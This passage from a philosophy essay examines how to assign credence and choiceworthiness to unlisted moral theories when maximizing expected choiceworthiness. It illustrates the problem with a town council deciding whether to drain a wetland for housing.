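Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), proposed that scientists avoid this problem by comparing theories in pairs. The ratio between the probabilities of two theories depends only on how probable each was before the evidence and how well each predicted it, so the catch-all doesn't affect the ratio. This works well for a physicist deciding which of two theories to work on, but it doesn't help the council, which already had the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 and chose to build based on it.

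Other writers would leave the catch-all out of people's credences. Shimony thought that each investigation defines its own "local" universe of discourse, and that probabilities make sense only within it. On this view, the council's 0.6 means that Theory 1 has a 60 percent chance of being true if one of the two theories is true. That is a sensible reading of the number, but the council has to act even though both theories may be false. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite credence or none at all.

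De Canson thinks these writers gave up too quickly. She argues that there is no good reason to reject catch-alls, and that thinking of new possibilities is best understood as becoming able to make finer distinctions among the possibilities one already had. One can say in her support that the credences in the listed theories are not very principled either. The council settled on 0.6 for Theory 1 without a formula, because it seemed about right, and a different council might reasonably have said 0.5. If rough judgment is good enough for the listed theories, it can't be what disqualifies the catch-all. The critics are still right that the council has much less to base its judgment on for the catch-all.

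Risk analysts face the same difficulty when they list the ways a power plant or a bridge could fail. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who worries only about the scenarios the analyst hasn't thought of. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, describes their answer, which was to add a category for everything left out, and notes that nobody knows what probability to give it. The economist G. L. S. Shackle called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that such a category is enough by itself. He preferred to measure how surprised a person would be by each possibility. These measures don't have to sum to a fixed total, so adding a new possibility doesn't require changing the old ones. But MEC can't use them, because it multiplies scores by probabilities.

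Someone who wants to use MEC therefore needs a specific credence for unlisted theories. That credence must be above zero if she believes her list may be incomplete, and the question is whether any evidence would narrow the remaining range.

### What scientists failed to think of

The history of science offers one kind of evidence. Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of alternatives that fit their evidence equally well and that later scientists came to believe. One of his main cases is the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who wanted to know why the cells of an embryo turn into different tissues. Weismann concluded that they receive different portions of the hereditary material as they divide. He did not consider that nearly every cell might get all of it and use different parts, which is what biologists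 now believe.

Stanford's argument concerns the common scientific practice of supporting a theory by showing that it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. This method works only if the true theory is among those scientists consider. If past scientists regularly left it out, present scientists have reason to think that they may have done so too, at least in fields where they can't check their theories more directly.

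Moral philosophers use much the same method as scientists. They compare theories by how well they account for intuitions about cases and favor the one with the fewest bad results. So if Stanford's argument works for science, one might expect it to work even better for ethics, where there are no experiments to expose a mistake.

However, the historical evidence is weaker in ethics. We can say that Weismann missed the truth about heredity because biologists have since found it. Philosophers have not agreed on a true moral theory, so we cannot say whether Aristotle or Hume missed it. The history shows only that earlier philosophers lacked theories that later ones took seriously.

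Past omissions can help us estimate how much credence unlisted theories should get. A philosopher who listed every moral theory she knew in 1750 would have missed Bentham's version of utilitarianism, as well as John Rawls's theory of justice and the view now known as prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit distinguished, both more than two centuries later. If a reasonable person today has credence 0.3 in theories that nobody had stated in 1750, then by that person's standards the philosopher should have given at least 0.3 to theories missing from her list. The figure is only an illustration, but anyone can work out their own without knowing which theory is true. Someone who arrives at a large number for 1750 needs a reason to give a much smaller one to the theories that are missing today.

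Michael Devitt has replied to Stanford that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to present ones. The same may be true of ethics. Far more people work in ethics now than in 1750, and they come from more varied backgrounds. They also search deliberately, by constructing cases meant to refute existing theories. But a larger and better search could also find new theories more quickly, and a field that keeps finding new theories probably has more to find.

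### How likely is an unrecognized catastrophe?

Williams gives another reason, besides the argument from history, to think our society is probably guilty of some great wrong without knowing it. There are very many ways to go badly wrong. A society might be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, or which of its duties are most urgent. Even if it is probably right on each question, it is much less likely to be right on all of them.

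Suppose there are fifteen questions on which a mistake would be catastrophic, and a society has a 95 percent chance of being right about each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent, so a catastrophe is more likely than not. This result depends heavily on independence. If a society that reasons well about one question tends to reason well about the others, the chance of at least one mistake is lower, and it could be as low as 5 percent if the mistakes always occurred together.

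Only part of this probability comes from missing theories. A society can also go badly wrong by ignoring a view it knows, such as the view that farm animals matter as much as people, or by holding false beliefs about which creatures feel pain. We can't tell from Williams's arguments how large the part from missing theories is.

### Counting unseen kinds

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much they have not yet seen. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an ecologist catches 200 insects in the wetland and finds that 12 species have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next insect will belong to a species not yet in the sample is

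number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations = 12/200 = 6 percent

To see why this works, suppose the ecologist removes one insect at random from the sample. Its species will be missing from the other 199 only if it was the only member of its species there. That is true of 12 of the 200 insects, so the chance of removing such an insect is 6 percent.

One could try the same thing with moral theories. Suppose the council asks 100 moral philosophers which theory they accept, and five theories get exactly one supporter each. The estimated chance that the next philosopher will name a theory none of the others named is then 5 percent. If the council keeps hearing new theories, its list probably lacks some that other people already hold, and it should consult more people.

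But the council can't use the estimate to judge how likely it is that the true theory is one nobody holds. The ecologist's next insect comes from the same wetland as the other 200, whereas the true moral theory is not a random draw from the views of philosophers. A theory that nobody has thought of could be true, even though it wouldn't turn up in a survey of any size.

The answers are not independent either, because philosophers read one another's work and teach their students. This influence may concentrate support on a few theories, which would reduce the number of theories with a single supporter and make the estimate too low.

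Finally, nobody has settled how to count moral theories, whereas insects are already classified into species. If the council accepts only the answers "consequentialism", "deontology" and "virtue ethics", probably no theory will have exactly one supporter, and the estimate will be zero. If it asks for each philosopher's complete view, no two answers will match and the estimate will be 100 percent. The council could get almost any number in between by choosing how finely to divide the answers.

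### What people do with "all other problems"

Someone who can't calculate a credence for the catch-all might rely on what seems reasonable to her. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this when the answer can be checked. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. One group's tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". This group estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

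The people with the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8 percent. On the shorter trees, that branch also had to cover the missing causes, so its share should have risen by whatever the first group had given to them. It rose much less:

| Causes left out | Share that "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
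| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The second of these groups saw a diagram of car trouble that left out the battery, and they still assigned more than three quarters of all failures to the remaining causes. Expertise did not remove the effect. Mechanics with an average of 15 years of experience assigned a total of 44 percent to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine when the diagram named those other causes separately, and 22 percent when it lumped them together. Splitting a branch of the diagram in two also made people think it more important.

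Later studies found the same effect with other people and subjects. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo (1988) found it among hospitality managers judging why restaurants fail. Researchers have disagreed about the cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of causes they can't see on the page (availability). They may think of a dead battery but count it as part of the starting system (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

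The last two explanations make the behavior look more reasonable. Someone who counts a dead battery under "starting system" has not forgotten it, and someone who trusts an expert's list has a reason to think the omitted causes are rare. Similarly, a student whose ethics textbook covers four theories could infer that the authors left out only implausible ones. That inference would be fair for theories the authors knew and rejected, but she could not extend it to theories they had never come across.

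Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes, and that spelling out what a description includes increases its support. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 percent on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages were 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73 percent even though the two questions cover the same deaths. On this account, a catch-all is at a particular disadvantage because it doesn't spell out any of the possibilities it includes.

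These experiments don't measure how people treat missing moral theories. In the car study, the shorter trees could be judged against the full one, but ethics has no full tree. The omitted causes were also familiar, so a participant could have recalled them with some effort, which is impossible with a theory that nobody has thought of. The bias in ethics is therefore likely to be at least as strong, but the error for cars, a factor of about three, is not a reliable correction for ethics. A person can conclude only that her first guess about the catch-all is probably too low. According to Derbyshire, if she keeps that guess, the probability she reserved for the catch-all runs out as new possibilities emerge, and she has to lower her estimates for the possibilities she had already named.

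### Are new theories mostly refinements?

There is still a case for giving the catch-all little credence, because philosophers rarely invent a moral theory from nothing. Bentham's utilitarianism had predecessors, including Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in 1725 about the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers. Rawls drew on a social contract tradition that goes back to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. Prioritarianism is a variation on utilitarianism. If most new theories are like this, a list that includes the main families covers most of what philosophers will come up with, and a new version can take its credence from what was assigned to its family.

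De Canson's distinction between internal and lateral awareness growth helps to state the disagreement. Growth is internal when someone learns to divide a possibility she already had, as when the owner of the wrapped book learns that poems can be in prose or in verse. It is lateral when the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones, as short stories are with novels and poems. The optimist about lists thinks that growth in ethics is mostly internal.

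The historical examples support this to some degree, but they depend on how one defines the families, and it's easy to define them broadly in hindsight. Consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on how good its outcome is, is the clearest example. Philosophers can restate many rule-based theories as consequentialist ones by counting rule-breaking as part of what makes an outcome bad. A family that broad will include most theories anyone proposes, so credence in it gives very little guidance about what to do.

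Broad entries make a list easier to complete, but they can be too coarse for calculating expected choiceworthiness. Theory 3, for example, could be classified as a form of consequentialism on which the survival of species is part of what makes an outcome good. A council with a credence of 0.6 in "consequentialism" could then say that its list had always included the true theory, and keep its catch-all close to zero. But Theories 1 and 3 differ about building, so to average their scores the council would still need to know about Theory 3 and decide how much of the 0.6 to give it.

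## Can a catch-all theory be given a choiceworthiness?

The catch-all, "some theory not on this list", is the broadest entry a list can have. It covers Theory 3 along with every other theory the council has never considered, so the trouble with averaging over a broad entry is at its worst here. Suppose, though, that the council has settled on a credence *q* for the catch-all by rough judgment. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is then

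EC(*a*) = (1 − *q*) × *E*(*a*) + *q* × *C*(*a*)

where *E*(*a*) is the average over the listed theories, which is 6 for building (A) and 2 for leaving the land alone (B). *C*(*a*) is the average choiceworthiness of *a* over the unlisted theories, with each one weighted by how probable it is if none of the listed theories is true.

### Only the gap matters

As with the listed theories, only differences affect the choice. So the council doesn't need *C*(A) and *C*(B) separately, but only the gap, *C*(B) − *C*(A), which is B's average lead on the unlisted theories. If we call this *L*, the overall lead for building is (1 − *q*) × 4 − *q* × *L*, and the council should leave the land alone when

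*L* > 4 × (1 − *q*) / *q*

This is the tipping point for a single missing theory turned around, with the credence fixed and the stakes unknown.

| Credence in the catch-all (*q*) | Average lead for B that reverses the choice (*L*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 30% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 4 |

The council doesn't need an exact figure for *L* either, only which side of the threshold it falls on. At a credence of 10 percent, the unlisted theories would have to favor leaving the land alone by more than 36 points on average to change the decision. Theory 3 favors it by 30, and some of the other unlisted theories presumably favor building, which lowers the average. If building has a comfortable lead and *q* is small, a council might therefore guess that it is safe to build, though the guess is much riskier at a credence of 30 percent.

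The council lacks the usual basis for even guessing the catch-all's choiceworthiness. It scores building on Theory 3 by working out what follows for the snails if species matter in themselves. It cannot do this for the catch-all, which contains no principle that implies anything about snails or houses. Because *C*(*a*) is a weighted average, the council would also have to know how credence divides among the unlisted theories.

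*L* also depends on the units used to measure each theory. Suppose the catch-all contained just two theories, equally probable, one favoring B by 30 and the other favoring A by 10. *L* would be 10. If the council measured the first theory in units half as large, B's lead under that theory would be 60 and *L* would be 25. At a credence of 20 percent the threshold is 16, so the choice of unit would determine whether the town builds. The council can't set the exchange rate for a theory it can't describe by looking for a value that theory shares with others, and some unlisted theories may have no numerical scores to convert.

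### Does "some other theory" mean anything?

A catch-all can have a choiceworthiness only if it is a meaningful proposition. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the widest kind, which they call an *objective catch-all*, is meaningful. It covers every possibility that a person has left out. To grasp it, she would need some idea of the set of all possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones she knows. But she can't describe many of that set's members, and the set may not exist. The doubt is especially serious for moral theories, given the argument that no collection could contain all of them.

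A proposition can be vague and still be useful in deliberation. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider that "some unusual road incident" could occur, without thinking of collisions or swooping magpies in particular. Steele and Stefánsson think people reason with abstract propositions like this all the time. They therefore accept a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out and might later be able to describe. They include it only for people who have this suspicion, because someone who never wonders whether her list is complete doesn't reason with a catch-all.

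De Canson thinks every incomplete list of theories comes with a catch-all, because anyone who has a credence in a proposition also has one in its negation. Someone with a credence in "it will rain" also has one in "it won't rain", which isn't mysterious even though it covers sunshine, snow and much else. Likewise, a council with credences in Theories 1 and 2 also has a credence in "neither theory is true". She adds that people often have credences in propositions they don't understand. If a physicist tells a layperson that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands them no better than "some other theory".

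Her argument works well for the credence. MEC needs credences that sum to 1, and "neither theory is true" makes up the difference exactly, whatever it covers. But it covers too much to score easily, including even the view that no moral theory is true and neither option is better than the other. The council's actual suspicion might be narrower, for instance that it has overlooked something about living things other than people. That suspicion is specific enough to suggest that *L* is positive, but it doesn't cover every way in which both theories could be false, so some credence would be left over.

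De Canson doesn't try to give the catch-all a value, but one of her examples could be extended to do so. Suppose the person with the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature. She can infer that it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems, and if she has enjoyed this friend's presents before, she can also expect to enjoy this one. The council is more like de Canson's physicist, who expects current theories to fail because so many earlier ones did. He has good reason for a high credence in "some other theory" but no idea what that theory will imply.

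### Unknown outcomes and unknown theories

Most proposals for valuing the unknown concern unknown outcomes rather than unknown moral theories, and the difference matters for MEC. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) consider a choice between two drugs for the same illness. Patients have taken the old one for years without surprises. The new one is more effective in tests but might have long-term side effects that nobody has imagined. Karni and Vierø add a consequence called "none of the above" to the known consequences, success and failure, and give it a utility of its own.

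Suppose success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. The old drug succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds 80 percent of the time, fails 10 percent of the time, and has an unimagined consequence 10 percent of the time. If that consequence has utility *u*, the new drug has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.1*u* and the old one 0.7. The patient should take the new drug unless *u* is below −1, which would put the unimagined consequence further below failure than success is above it.

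A single number is enough for the patient because the two drugs differ in how likely they are to produce an unknown consequence. The council's options don't differ in this way, because building houses can't make a moral theory true. The probability that the true theory is unlisted is *q* whichever option the council chooses. If the catch-all had one value for both options, it would add the same amount to both totals and wouldn't affect which is larger. To affect the choice, it needs one value for building and a different one for leaving the land alone, and a general attitude toward the unknown can't supply both.

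Steele and Stefánsson's model is closer to what the council needs, because it gives each option its own entry under the catch-all. But it too deals with unknown states of the world and unknown outcomes, and it takes a person's basic values as given. A patient who gets a rash she never imagined can still judge it, because she already cares about pain and comfort. The council may know exactly what will happen to the houses and the snails, but it lacks the standard for judging those outcomes. Any method that uses one's present values to estimate how good or bad the unknown will be therefore leaves out the council's uncertainty about that standard.

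### Could the council simply assign a value?

Critics of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, raise the outcome version of this problem. They object that people are unaware of many of the most important long-run effects of what they do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2025) that an agent can include a catch-all state for everything she is unaware of, and assign a probability to the state and a utility to its outcomes. If she later describes part of that state, her calculation might change, but this wouldn't show that her earlier decision was irrational. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to ordinary missing information, as when someone reasonably carries an umbrella on a day that turns out dry.

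Greaves and MacAskill concede that such assessments can turn out very wrong. They say that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future would probably have missed the value of advancing science, and might have worked to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

The critics reply that Greaves and MacAskill never explain where the utility of the catch-all comes from. A decision is rational given one's assessments only if those assessments already take the unknown into account, and the question was how to do that. This objection seems right. Greaves and MacAskill have a good answer to anyone who blames a person for failing to foresee the unforeseeable, but they have not shown that person how to assign a utility to the catch-all. Their medieval example also goes further than they need. A medieval planner who cared about saving souls might have had the wrong values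 as well as the wrong forecast, and a better forecast would not have corrected those values.

One might try to justify a choiceworthiness for the catch-all theory by arguing that the unknown reasons cancel out, arguing that unlisted theories resemble listed ones, consulting the record of past surprises, or working backward from a person's choices.

### Do the unknown reasons cancel out?

The simplest argument for setting *L* to 0 is that the council has no idea what the unlisted theories imply, and so has no reason to expect them to favor one option over the other. If *L* is 0, the catch-all never reverses a choice. *L* would also be 0 if every unlisted theory were exactly as probable as its reversal.

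The argument works for some choices. Suppose the town must build on one of two plots that are alike in every respect anyone has noticed. Anything the unlisted theories count as important is as likely to be on one plot as on the other. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts this kind of reasoning for the unforeseeable effects of trivial acts. She thinks it fails when there are real reasons on both sides that are hard to weigh against each other.

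The wetland is a case of the second sort. Over the past few centuries, many new moral views have extended concern to beings that earlier views ignored, and draining a wetland kills many such beings, which is a reason to think *L* is positive. But the council members all own homes, and may have thought too little about what a town owes to people who don't. People may also find it easier to think of objections to acting than to doing nothing. Those are reasons to think *L* is negative. It would be a coincidence if the reasons on each side balanced exactly.

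Critics of longtermism press this objection against the claim that unknown effects cancel. They also point out that a discovery upsets the balance. Suppose the council sets *L* at 0 and then comes across Theory 3, which moves from the catch-all to the list. The discovery is also evidence about the theories still in the catch-all. It suggests that the council tends to overlook the natural world, so other theories it has missed may also oppose building. It might instead suggest that the council has now found the main thing it was overlooking, and that the remaining theories are more favorable to houses. Nobody would expect these two inferences to be equally strong.

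A defender of symmetry can reply that the council doesn't yet know which discovery it will make. It might come across Theory 3 or a theory that makes housing far more urgent, so the possible changes to *L* could average out to zero. Steele and Stefánsson offer arguments for a related principle, on which a person's present credences should match the ones she expects to have after becoming more aware. By similar reasoning, if the council expected discoveries to raise *L*, it should raise *L* already.

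This shows that setting *L* at 0 can be consistent, but it doesn't give the council a reason to do so. The same principle would allow an *L* of 15 if the council expected its figure to average 15 after its discoveries. The critics' underlying objection is that appealing to symmetry treats evidence on both sides that one can't add up as if it were no evidence. If the council has reasons in both directions and can't weigh them, then 0 is as arbitrary as any other nearby number. The choice among those numbers matters little when the threshold is 36, but it could decide the matter if the two options were nearly tied on the listed theories.

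### Are unlisted theories like the listed ones?

The council could assume that the unlisted theories resemble the ones it knows, rather than that they are neutral. If the resemblance is complete, the unlisted theories favor building by 4 points on average, and building's overall lead stays at 4 whatever *q* is. If it is partial, they might favor building by 2, and with *q* at 10 percent the lead would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Extrapolation of this kind never reverses a choice, because the catch-all favors the same option as the list. It differs from symmetry only in the size of the lead.

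It is most plausible when very different theories agree. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all hold that a passerby should pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond if the only harm to her is wet shoes. Since these theories have so little in common, the next theory that someone proposes will probably agree too. The wetland offers much weaker support because the council's two theories disagree. The lead of 4 therefore reflects how the council weighed them rather than any pattern that a third theory might continue.

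Extrapolation also requires the listed theories to be a fair sample, and people do not collect moral theories at random. They learn them from parents, teachers and books, and find some easier to think of than others. The critics of longtermism make the same point about the effects people happen to foresee. They add that not knowing which way the sample is biased is no reason to assume it is unbiased.

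The council can partly tell the direction of the bias. Both of its theories count only people, either those who need houses or those who will live in the town later, so theories that count anything else are overrepresented in the catch-all. Suppose half of the credence in the catch-all belongs to theories that count only people and, like the list, favor building by 4. The other half belongs to theories that also count other living things and favor leaving the land alone by 20. Then *L* is (20 − 4)/2 = 8, whereas extrapolating from the list gives −4. At a credence of 40 percent in the catch-all, the threshold is 6, so a council that extrapolated would wrongly choose to build.

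A theory is often missing because it gives weight to something nobody on the council had noticed, and people tend to be careless with things they haven't noticed. The choice that looks best on the listed theories may do well partly by sacrificing things that only unlisted theories value, as building sacrifices the snails. Extrapolation is least reliable in these cases.

### How past surprises turned out

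Past experience might indicate which way the bias runs. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) reason from past oversights to present ones, much as Stanford does for scientific theories. They count a claim as supported by "historical induction" if it has been true in the past and the person doesn't believe that it was ever false. The claim "there are possibilities I am unaware of" meets both conditions. One can also reason from other people's oversights, since if everyone else plainly misses something, it would be strange to be the sole exception.

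Induction can also indicate whether surprises are usually good or bad. Grant and Quiggin's *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012) gives the example of someone deciding whether to approve a project. She knows of one hazard, but there may be a worse one that only a costly study would reveal.

We can put numbers on their example. The project brings benefits of 10, and the hazard she knows about has a 20 percent chance of costing 20, so approval looks worth 10 − 4 = 6. But it is equally likely that the site instead has a hazard with a 20 percent chance of costing 100, which would make approval worth 10 − 20 = −10. Approval without a study is therefore worth −2 on average. If she commissions a study for 1 and approves the project only when the worse hazard is absent, she gets 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 3, or 2 after paying for the study. But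 on the possibilities she knows, no result could change her mind, so the study looks like a waste of money.

Grant and Quiggin propose two rules for people whose past surprises have mostly been unpleasant. The strong rule excludes every plan open to unfavorable surprises if a secure alternative exists. Under this rule, the decision-maker would reject the project without a study and get 0, which is better than −2. The modified rule also allows a plan with a fallback that limits the loss. It lets her commission the study, approve the project if nothing worse turns up, and get 2.

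These rules don't supply a value for the catch-all, and Grant and Quiggin don't think induction can. They say induction gives no well-defined probabilities, so a person can't use it to compute an expected payoff. Instead, the rules restrict which plans she may consider, and she maximizes among those that remain. Steele and Stefánsson see no need to treat the unknown so differently from the known. They think a policymaker may judge the catch-all's utility to be negative because the unforeseen results of major technological change have been harmful in the past. That would be a rough estimate from evidence, like many of the other utilities in her calculation.

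Suppose the council follows their advice, looks up earlier decisions to build on wild land, and asks how theories that people later came to accept would judge those decisions. If those theories favored leaving the land alone by 12 points on average, the council could set *L* at 12. At a credence of 10 percent in the catch-all, building still leads by 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4. At 30 percent, it trails by 0.8, and the council should leave the land alone. Unlike symmetry and extrapolation, this method can change which option the council should choose.

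The result depends on which past decisions the council treats as similar. If it had looked up towns that refused to build homes for people who needed them, many of those refusals might be wrong under later theories about what people owe to the poor, which would make *L* negative. Grant and Quiggin's own applications also differ. Induction supports caution about environmental hazards. In scientific research, they note, people often hope for unforeseen results, so a rule that avoided surprises would defeat the purpose.

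The method is also somewhat weaker for moral theories than for outcomes. If a drug unexpectedly causes blindness, everyone can agree that this is bad, because they already cared about sight. But if an earlier decision is wrong according to a later theory, it was a mistake only if that theory is closer to the truth. The council can reasonably believe that it is, perhaps because the later theory has survived more criticism, but the record doesn't establish this. The record also includes only theories that people eventually found, so it provides little evidence about theories that nobody will ever think of.

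Grant and Quiggin's strong rule is also hard to apply in ethics because it needs a secure option, one whose payoff doesn't depend on anything unknown. In their example this is the status quo. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every course of action carries some risk. Grant and Quiggin agree that their rule makes sense only where a secure option exists. In ethics there may never be one. Leaving the wetland alone has familiar effects, but on some unlisted theory it may be a grave wrong to people who have nowhere to live.

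### Reading the value off a choice

Economists often infer how much people value something from what they choose, and Karni and Vierø extend this method to the unknown. In their example, each of the two drugs can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", which makes nine combinations. Four involve only known consequences, and the other five involve at least one unknown consequence. Karni and Vierø consider only preferences over bets that can be settled afterwards. Someone can therefore promise to deliver an undiscovered consequence in the five cases where something new turns up, but not in the four where nothing does.

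These bets can measure the utility of the unknown. Suppose a patient who learns that an unimagined consequence has turned up, but not what it is, would be indifferent between living with it and taking a 30 percent chance of success with a 70 percent chance of failure. Its utility for her is then 0.3. If she thinks the unknown consequence would be worse than failure, a different bet is needed. For example, if she is indifferent between certain failure and an even chance of success or the unknown consequence, its utility is −1. Karni and Vierø prove that if her preferences satisfy a set of axioms much like the usual ones for expected utility, a single utility for the unknown fits all her choices.

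Steele and Stefánsson apply a similar idea to solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the necessary scale, and many of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might choose it if she were sure that one of the outcomes she can describe would occur, but decide against it all things considered. If her preferences are coherent, she must think that the policy is worse than doing nothing in the cases she can't describe, by enough to outweigh its advantage in the others.

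Suppose building would lead by 4 if the council were sure that Theory 1 or Theory 2 was true, but the council decides not to build after allowing a 10 percent chance that neither is. By the threshold formula, it must be treating *L* as at least 36. This is only a lower bound, but it is in the units of the listed theories, so the council does not need an exchange rate. If the council members think that no plausible theory could put so much weight on a wetland, their fear may be exaggerated and they should reconsider their refusal.

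However, the method derives a value from a decision, and the council hasn't decided yet. It wanted the value to help it decide. It could reuse a value from an earlier choice, such as its refusal to build on a meadow, but the unlisted theories may favor one side more strongly for wetlands than for meadows. Karni and Vierø avoid this problem because their unknown consequence has the same utility whichever drug produces it. The council's catch-all needs a separate score for each option in every new choice.

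Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of the unknown as a person's fear of the unknown or excitement about it. It is sensible to consider these feelings when choosing a drug for oneself. In ethics, though, considering them would mean that a timid council and a bold one with the same evidence should treat the same snails differently. Steele and Stefánsson's interpretation is more suitable because they think the utility can rest on evidence about what has happened before. But then the justification comes from the evidence, and the council's preference only records its interpretation of that evidence.

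The exact version of the method also breaks down in ethics because nobody can settle the bets. A patient eventually finds out whether a drug had an effect that no one had imagined, but nobody finds out whether the true moral theory is one the council never considered, and nobody could pay out a prize measured in that theory's units. Steele and Stefánsson add a limitation that applies to unknown outcomes as well. One can isolate the value of the catch-all only by comparing it with cases that a person takes herself to understand fully. If she suspects that *every* case she can describe hides some further detail, she has no baseline. A council is in this position if it doubts that Theory 1 itself is complete, perhaps because the council forgot that houses on a wetland can flood. Its refusal to build would show that it is worried, but not whether the worry concerns a missing theory or the theories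 it already has.

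## What should one do if the catch-all has no precise value?

If none of these methods gives the council a value for the catch-all, it still has to decide about the wetland. It can accept that the sum has no answer, replace the missing number with a range, plan for the worst number in the range, or leave the catch-all out and act on the two theories it has. These options can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

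### One missing number

Suppose the council has 20 percent credence in the catch-all. Building leads by 4 on the listed theories, so its overall lead is 0.8 × 4 plus 0.2 times its lead on the unlisted theories. If its lead on the unlisted theories is undefined, so is the total. This is true for any nonzero credence in the catch-all, however small. MacAskill and Ord, who restrict MEC to theories with comparable scores, would have to say that it does not apply here.

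Nihilism, the view that no option is better than, or even as good as, any other, causes the same trouble. In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, MacAskill (2013) argues that because a nihilistic theory gives the options no scores, even the slightest credence in it leaves every option's expected choiceworthiness undefined. Few people can be certain that nihilism is false, so MEC would hardly ever rank anyone's options.

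Jacob Ross offers one answer in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He imagines having to send a runaway trolley left or right, with a credence of 1 percent in a theory on which left is better and 99 percent in nihilism. His credence in the first theory gives him a reason to go left, and nihilism gives him no reason to go right. He can therefore ignore nihilism, however probable he finds it.

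Ross seems to assume that one should choose an option if some theories favor it and none favors the alternative. MacAskill showed that this principle can require circular choices when theories leave some options unranked. Suppose one theory ranks O above P, another ranks P above Q, and a third ranks Q above O, and none compares its remaining option with the other two. The principle then requires choosing O over P, P over Q, and Q over O. MacAskill concluded that one may ignore a theory in this way only if it rates the options as equal, which nihilism does not do.

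Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, replies that Ross needs only a thinner notion of equality, which Tarsney takes from John Broome. On this notion, two options are equal if neither is better than the other and both are better than the same things and worse than the same things. If nothing is better than anything else, every pair of options trivially meets this condition, so people can ignore nihilism after all. The theories in the circle do not meet it. The theory that ranks O above P does not rank Q above P, so O and Q are not equal under that theory.

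Another difficulty worries Tarsney more. On an extreme form of nihilism, no claim about what anyone should do is true, including the principle that lets Ross ignore nihilism. Someone 99 percent sure of this view should be at least 99 percent sure that the principle is false. Tarsney thinks the only solution is to hold that some requirements of rationality apply to people whether or not they believe in them. The difficulty matters less to a council that gives nihilism little credence, since it can still think the principle is probably true.

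The council can't ignore the whole catch-all on these grounds, though. Ross could set nihilism aside because he knew it gave him no reason to choose either option. The council expects many of the unlisted theories to favor one option or the other, some of them strongly, but it doesn't know which. Without a value for the catch-all, it can't calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness, but it shouldn't treat the missing value as zero.

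Ross's argument does cover part of the catch-all. Nihilism is one way both of the council's theories could be false, so the council can ignore whatever share of the 20 percent it gives to nihilism.

### Filling the gaps in every possible way

MacAskill and colleagues discuss theories that rank some options but not others. Such a theory might rank an outstanding career as a clarinetist above a mediocre one as a philosopher, but not rank excellent careers in the two fields against each other. They suggest considering every set of scores that respects the theory's rankings. One option is then more appropriate than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every such set.

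This works if the gaps are small. But suppose someone is 99.99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has a credence of 0.01 percent in a theory on which nobody's well-being is comparable with anyone else's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache, and on utilitarianism these options score 1,000,000 and 1. The other theory doesn't rank them, so one permissible way to fill the gap gives curing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives 1 point. Curing the headache then has an expected score of about 100 million, compared with about 1 million for saving the lives. Since other ways of filling the gap favor saving the lives, there is no verdict.

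To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling the theory that has the gap so that its scores vary as much as utilitarianism's. Then, however one fills the gap, the headache option can score higher on that theory by only about as much as saving the hundred lives scores higher on utilitarianism. Since utilitarianism has nearly all the credence, saving the lives has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

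The council could do the same with its catch-all. With only two options, two theories have the same variance when the gap between the options is the same on both. If the council matched the catch-all to Theory 1, on which the gap is 10, building would still lead by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 in the worst case, so the council could safely build.

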